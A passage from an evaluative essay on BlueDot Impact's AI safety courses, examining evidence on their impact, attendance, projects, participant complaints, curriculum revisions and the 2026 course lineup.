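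Bernardi, one of those two founders, was more cautious. In his essay on educational courses, he wrote that people take a course because they are already interested in the subject, so its organisers will never know which of the participants' later steps the course caused. This undercuts both BlueDot's confidence about the 20 and its claim about the 85. BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* also says it is very difficult to measure directly whether the course leads more people to have a positive impact.

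"Never" is probably too strong. Of the round's 450 applicants, 342 got a place, and the organisers could have looked up the other 108 in the same way. But the two groups would have differed from the start, because the organisers chose the applicants they thought best. A lottery among borderline applicants would have given a fairer comparison.

Even if the organisers had chosen all 342 at random, a comparison with 108 others would have had a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. If the course brought 20 extra people into the field, the effect would be about six points, too small to detect reliably in one round. BlueDot would have had to combine several rounds, which it could have planned to do as the course grew.

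BlueDot Impact now advertises that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles" within six months of finishing a course. This figure has the same weakness as the 2022 one, and it also depends on what counts as impactful. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* argues that getting someone into the right role faster differs from bringing in someone who would never have found the field, and that a placement percentage doesn't show which of the two happened. BlueDot did at least try to distinguish them when it separated the 20 from the 85.

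80,000 Hours' *Survey results* describes the answers of 38 leaders of organisations working on AI safety. Asked how people could prepare for a job, they put BlueDot's courses first among the programmes that several of them named. Several said that a BlueDot course or a fellowship could give talented people, or those with one to three years of relevant experience, enough background in AI to be hired, except in technical research. This makes it more plausible that the later courses help people get jobs, although the leaders may simply have named the programme they knew best.

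Helping someone get a job also does less for the field if another good candidate would have taken it. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* cites an estimate by Weronika Żurek that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows would finish research programmes in 2026, while the field was short of senior mentors and experienced managers. If that is right, adding a junior researcher is worth less now than in 2022, when the field had far fewer junior researchers.

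## BlueDot's 2024 records and how the course was revised

The March 2024 round was the first alignment course for which BlueDot knew who attended each discussion and which readings they finished. Adam Jones, who developed the curriculum, published the figures in *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* (Jones, 2024). BlueDot ran the course again from June to October and reviewed it in much the same way.

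### Ratings, attendance and projects

In March, participants gave the core readings an average of 4.35 out of 5, across 6,118 ratings. They rated videos slightly higher than texts. Even the lowest-rated items, which included an article about the chip maker Nvidia and an introduction to interpretability, averaged 3.7. Only people who did the readings rated them, so the ratings for later weeks exclude participants who had left the course. Optional readings rarely had more than 20 readers.

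| Round | Attended the last discussion | Submitted a project | High-quality share of projects | Participants with a high-quality project |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2023 | 44% (estimate) | 17% | – | – |
| March 2024 | 74% or 71% | 36% | 42% | 15% |
| June 2024 | 67% | 50% | 56% | 28% |

The last column is the product of the two before it. Of every 100 participants in June, 50 submitted a project, and judges rated 28 of those 50 projects (56%) as high-quality.

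In July 2024, Jones reported March attendance of 74%, but in October BlueDot Impact reported 71% without explaining the change. BlueDot may have changed its list of participants in between. According to Jones (2024), in *Systems and processes retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, BlueDot's software had started removing anyone who missed two sessions in a row that spring, and a bug removed some people who hadn't. Attendance at the last discussion fell by either four or seven points in June, depending on which March figure is used. BlueDot suspected that the extra week it had added to the course caused the drop.

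The 2023 figure is harder to reconcile with Jamie Bernardi's essay on educational courses, which put average completion at BlueDot at about 75%. Asked by a reader what he meant by completion, he said he had been thinking of people who came to all eight discussions, and that he had quoted the figure from memory without checking it. His definition makes the gap harder to explain, because the share of people who attend all eight discussions can't be higher than the share who attend the last one. He was averaging over several courses, and some may have had higher completion than the 2023 alignment round. He may also have been remembering summer 2021, when about 71% of participants came to at least three quarters of the discussions. The 44% is probably more accurate for 2023, but BlueDot estimated it from patchy records, so attendance may have improved by less than the table suggests.

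Jones compares the March figures with eight-week online courses, which 2% to 15% of people usually complete. This comparison favors BlueDot, because anyone can sign up for most online courses, while BlueDot selects its participants from applicants. A fairer comparison is BlueDot's October 2023 course on pandemics, in which 62% attended the last discussion and 25% submitted a project.

The rise in projects is large, but the 2023 round is a weak baseline. BlueDot Impact called that round's project phase "totally unstructured and not helpful", and the projects were more about planning a career than doing research. The rise from 36% to 50% is more informative, since participants were doing similar work in both rounds. The improvement in quality is less certain. For the June round, BlueDot advertised for judges and gave them a work test, whereas it had previously relied on staff, contacts and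 some facilitators. It also told participants earlier how it would mark their projects.

BlueDot offered to reimburse costs of £50 to £2,000 for the March projects, and the median grant was £200. Most applicants said that without a grant they would have dropped the project or done a much more limited one. One participant had expected to spend thousands of pounds on running AI models, but worked out the cost because of the scheme and found that it was about £10.

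### Complaints that BlueDot acted on

BlueDot sent its March survey to everyone it had accepted, including those who dropped out, but did not report how many replied. Of those who answered the question about what had been most valuable, 63% mentioned the readings and exercises and 50% mentioned the group discussions.

The most common complaint was about the website where participants did their exercises. It often lost their answers, and 16% of replies mentioned technical problems with it. These problems continued in June, and in October BlueDot believed it had stopped the site from losing answers.

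The introductory week on machine learning confused several participants. It had readings and exercises but no discussion, and it coincided with an icebreaker session. BlueDot Impact explained at the time that it was removing this week before the June round. It moved the essential material into week 1, moved some of week 1 into week 2, and made other texts optional.

BlueDot also admitted that putting people into new cohorts for the March project phase was a mistake. It had hoped that participants with similar projects would help each other. Instead, people had to get used to a new meeting time and a group they did not know. Attendance fell from 74% at the last discussion to 54% at the first project session. One facilitator reported that the original cohorts had bonded, while the new ones were much less engaged and lost more people.

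In June, BlueDot kept cohorts together, and the drop was considerably smaller. It also added templates for proposals and write-ups, weekly goals, and examples of good projects from March. It could not tell which of these changes had worked, but concluded that an experiment with giving people feedback on their projects had not caused the smaller drop. Participants in both rounds mainly valued the project sessions for making them meet their goals. In June, some found 20 hours too short for a substantial project, and people often got stuck on programming problems and wanted expert help.

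In June, the interpretability session had the highest-rated readings of any session but also drew the most complaints from participants. Several found the texts very tricky, and more than one person suggested spreading them over two weeks. Jones had already asked publicly for better introductions to the subject after the March round, having found no excellent one.

In the March survey, 6% of replies included a request for more technical content. BlueDot added optional technical exercises to three sessions and linked to a separate programme with more of them. Some June participants still wanted more coding. The course was never meant to teach programming, and people who only wanted an overview could skip the exercises.

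Shrinking cohorts were harder to deal with. In June, BlueDot broke up some of the smallest and moved their members to other cohorts, sometimes with new meeting times. It gave one cohort little warning and no chance to carry on, which it later said was probably a mistake. BlueDot also let people switch cohorts when they could not make a session, and received 1,052 requests in the March round. Switching helped busy people keep up, but it could leave a cohort with few regular members. One participant remembered only two or three in theirs. BlueDot thought it had the balance about right.

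The most serious complaint came from some facilitators in the June round, who thought the course might not make its focus on catastrophic risk clear enough. BlueDot agreed and mainly blamed session 2, which covered what alignment is and was the only session whose readings had an average rating of 4 or less. BlueDot had also found from its interviews and the projects that participants often failed to grasp the impact of catastrophic risks, or misunderstood which work BlueDot thought mattered most. This is a large failing in a course meant to motivate people to reduce those risks.

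BlueDot planned a substantial rewrite of session 2 for October. A participant's notes from that December, *Blue Dot AI Alignment Course* (2024), give week 2 the alternative title "Building a case for why we should be worried!" The week opened with an article by Jones that defined alignment, explained what it would mean for AI to go well, and described how misalignment appears. The same participant had found a scenario by the AI risk writer Holden Karnofsky so realistic that it was depressing. The participant easily understood the week's purpose, but one person's notes can't establish whether the rewrite worked for others.

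BlueDot also considered cutting AI control, which covers ways to stop a system from doing harm even if its goals are wrong. It had added the topic to a new session in June, along with unlearning (making a model forget dangerous knowledge) and robustness to attack. Participants found control the least relevant of the three. Later sessions did not build on it, there were few good texts on it, and BlueDot thought people could easily learn it afterwards.

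### Complaints that no revision could satisfy

BlueDot Impact interviewed participants in the June round about ten weeks in and published a summary. Some said the course spent too much time on near-term risks, which could give people the wrong idea of how much was at stake. An equal number said it spent too much on long-term risks, which they said sounded like science fiction. One person thought the course was too positive about AI, and another thought it was too negative.

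Participants also disagreed about theory. Some wanted less of it and more experimental work such as interpretability, while one wanted a week on agent foundations and singular learning theory, a mathematical approach to how neural networks learn. In March, the few people who gave a reading a very low score were about as likely to find it too easy as too hard. Jones concluded from this that the level was right and saw no need to split the course by technical skill. The level may have been right for most people, since very low scores were rare, but both groups might have been happier in separate courses.

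BlueDot rejected some complaints. About 1% of replies to the March survey objected to the emphasis on careers, and one participant thought the session on careers felt out of character for what had been a very educational course. Jones replied that the course was meant to help people into technical safety work, and that the application page said so.

### What made the discussions work

The interviews are the best evidence on how the discussions worked, but they cover only people who finished the learning phase. BlueDot invited several who had dropped out, but none replied. The people interviewed also had reason to be polite.

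One of the participants' favourite activities was "teach-swap-explain". Each person researched a case before the session and explained it to a partner, and then the whole group discussed the cases. Participants said they did the exercise properly because somebody was relying on them. One disliked it because others had sometimes prepared badly or chosen the same case.

Participants also liked arguing in pairs about whether they agreed with a statement. In March, BlueDot had found that people agreed too much, so it tried more controversial statements during the week. Jones also noticed that asking how to improve a proposal led to better discussions than asking why it might fail or whether it was any good.

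Participants valued facilitators who let a good discussion run over slightly and cut a weak one short. They liked having time to think before answering, being drawn in by name after a long silence, and hearing their points summarised clearly. Good facilitators also pushed people to think critically, for example by asking whether something AI companies were saying was true. Facilitators' expertise mattered too, because pairs could get stuck on very technical material when neither person knew the answer, and some participants found that only the facilitator could clear up their confusion. Facilitators who could suggest papers for a project also impressed participants.

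Most interviewees used a chatbot to explain difficult papers. It sometimes made things up, especially if they had not given it the paper, and they found this out only in the session. One participant had studied the old AGISF curriculum alone, which Aldred had advised people to do while they waited for a place, and regretted not starting with the facilitated course.

BlueDot also asked people to explain RLHF about eight weeks after they had studied it. Most gave an accurate but vague account. They knew that human feedback steers a model towards responses that people rate highly, and that this can go wrong because people often prefer answers that flatter them or only look right.

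Few could explain in detail how the feedback gets into the model. BlueDot was looking for an answer that included the usual penalty for changing the model too much at once and the step that turns people's comparisons of responses into scores, much as chess results give players a rating.

This is a decent result for a part-time introduction, and better evidence of learning than a rating. It doesn't show how much people learnt on the course, because BlueDot had not asked them the same question at the start. These participants were still confused about inner and outer alignment, as were those in the summer 2021 survey.

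### From volunteers of the moment to Teaching Fellows

In 2024, BlueDot was hiring some facilitators as Teaching Fellows, who each led five to ten cohorts instead of the usual one or two. BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment Teaching Fellow*, an advert for the June round, offered £4,900 to £9,600 for 16 weeks at roughly 15 to 30 hours a week. Fellows also helped revise the session plans and offered participants individual calls.

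BlueDot's reason was that people who led several cohorts tended to run better discussions, give more useful feedback on the curriculum and do more for participants afterwards. Practice could explain this, since someone with eight cohorts leads the same session eight times a week. But good facilitators may also be more willing to take on extra cohorts, and BlueDot has not published a comparison of participants taught by Fellows with those taught by other facilitators.

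Training became part of the job for other facilitators too. In early 2025, BlueDot Impact advertised £1,180 for leading one group, including £240 for three training units before the discussions began. A later advert offered $250 per session, more than twice the earlier £80 per discussion, and the same amount for mentoring a participant individually. Both adverts warned that BlueDot sometimes disbanded or reshuffled groups because of poor attendance.

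### The missing governance records

Almost all of this evidence is about the alignment track. BlueDot Impact's blog index up to October 2024 includes reviews of the alignment course, but only an analysis of advertising for the governance course. The alignment reports contain a few findings about governance. Keeping cohorts together seemed to help the April 2024 governance round, according to Jones, and governance participants were more likely to want whole-group discussion instead of breakout rooms. In the alignment course's session on governance, some June participants and a facilitator thought the discussion was too centred on the United States or led people to assume that Russia was a bad actor.

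### The courses in late 2026

In September 2024, the alignment and governance courses each took 13 weeks, with four weeks of introductory material, four of core content and five of projects. BlueDot Impact's *Modular AI Safety courses proposal* suggested splitting them into smaller pieces. BlueDot stressed that this was only a proposal, but its courses became shorter. Its *AI Alignment Fast-Track*, a course that ran from Monday to Friday, had its final round in February 2025.

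By 2026, BlueDot Impact listed four facilitated courses, one of them on biosecurity. The other three replaced the old alignment and governance tracks. *AGI Strategy* is where most people start, *Technical AI Safety* covers the technical research, and *Frontier AI Governance* covers policy and institutions. All are free and online, and participants meet in small groups of about eight for two hours at a time.

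| Course | Total time | Pace | Preparation for each discussion | Background needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AGI Strategy | 25 hours | 5 days or 5 weeks | 3 hours | None in particular |
| Technical AI Safety | 30 hours | 6 days or 6 weeks | 2–3 hours | Basics of how language models work |
| Frontier AI Governance | About 40 hours | 6 days or 6 weeks | 4–5 hours | Some familiarity with AI helps |

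In July 2026, BlueDot Impact described the governance course as a 25-hour course and recommended taking AGI Strategy first. By late November, it took about 40 hours and had no prerequisite.

The facilitators who had found the focus on catastrophic risk unclear would find it clearer in BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* course. A spring 2026 unit list includes a whole unit on "Pathways to Harm". Participants first spend an hour and a half mapping and ranking the threats. The options after that cover the concentration of power, pandemics, the collapse of critical infrastructure, and gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence as AI takes over more of what they do. The next unit is about defences.

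This also settles the dispute over near-term and long-term risks, mostly in favor of long-term risks. BlueDot tells applicants that the governance course is about the most advanced AI and AGI, not companies' internal rules for using AI. People who mainly want to discuss present-day harms can therefore see before they apply that the course has a different focus. Michel and Cheng, who in 2023 wanted more debate about whether AI is an existential risk, might still be disappointed. AGI Strategy examines both good and bad outcomes, but BlueDot aims it at people who already think that AI companies have no serious plan for making AGI go well.

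Participants can now apply for a separate 30-hour Project Sprint after Technical AI Safety, with weekly mentoring from an expert. This addresses the June complaints about too little time and technical help. But the sprint requires coding experience, whereas in 2024 participants could also write an explainer or a policy proposal. Its completion rate would also not be comparable with the 50% of June 2024, because only people who want to do a project would apply.

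The technical course assumes participants know the basics of how language models are trained, and BlueDot offers a two-hour introduction for those who don't. This should make the interpretability readings less of a shock. The course also covers AI control, which BlueDot considered cutting in 2024. Its advertised topics do not include agent foundations.

Recent accounts by participants are positive but few. In *Completing the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Course*, a software engineer who had already read about the subject writes that the course filled in many gaps and that the interpretability unit changed what they were working on. Another participant's summary of the 2025 course, *Technical AI Safety*, describes work on filtering training data, testing models for dangerous behaviour, and AI deception. The participant who had criticised AGI Strategy for overlooking the Global South told a reader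 that a cohort mainly adds a community. They were still working out how useful it was, and felt that it favoured certain kinds of people and places. Frontier AI Governance now includes China and international coordination, but BlueDot says it still relies heavily on American examples.

BlueDot says that the intensive and part-time versions have the same content and lead to the same outcome. It has published no evidence that people who take the course in one week remember as much as those who take it over five or six. The organisers of the three-day reading weekend in 2022 had also worried about retention. Asking participants to explain RLHF eight weeks after the course would be a simple way to check.
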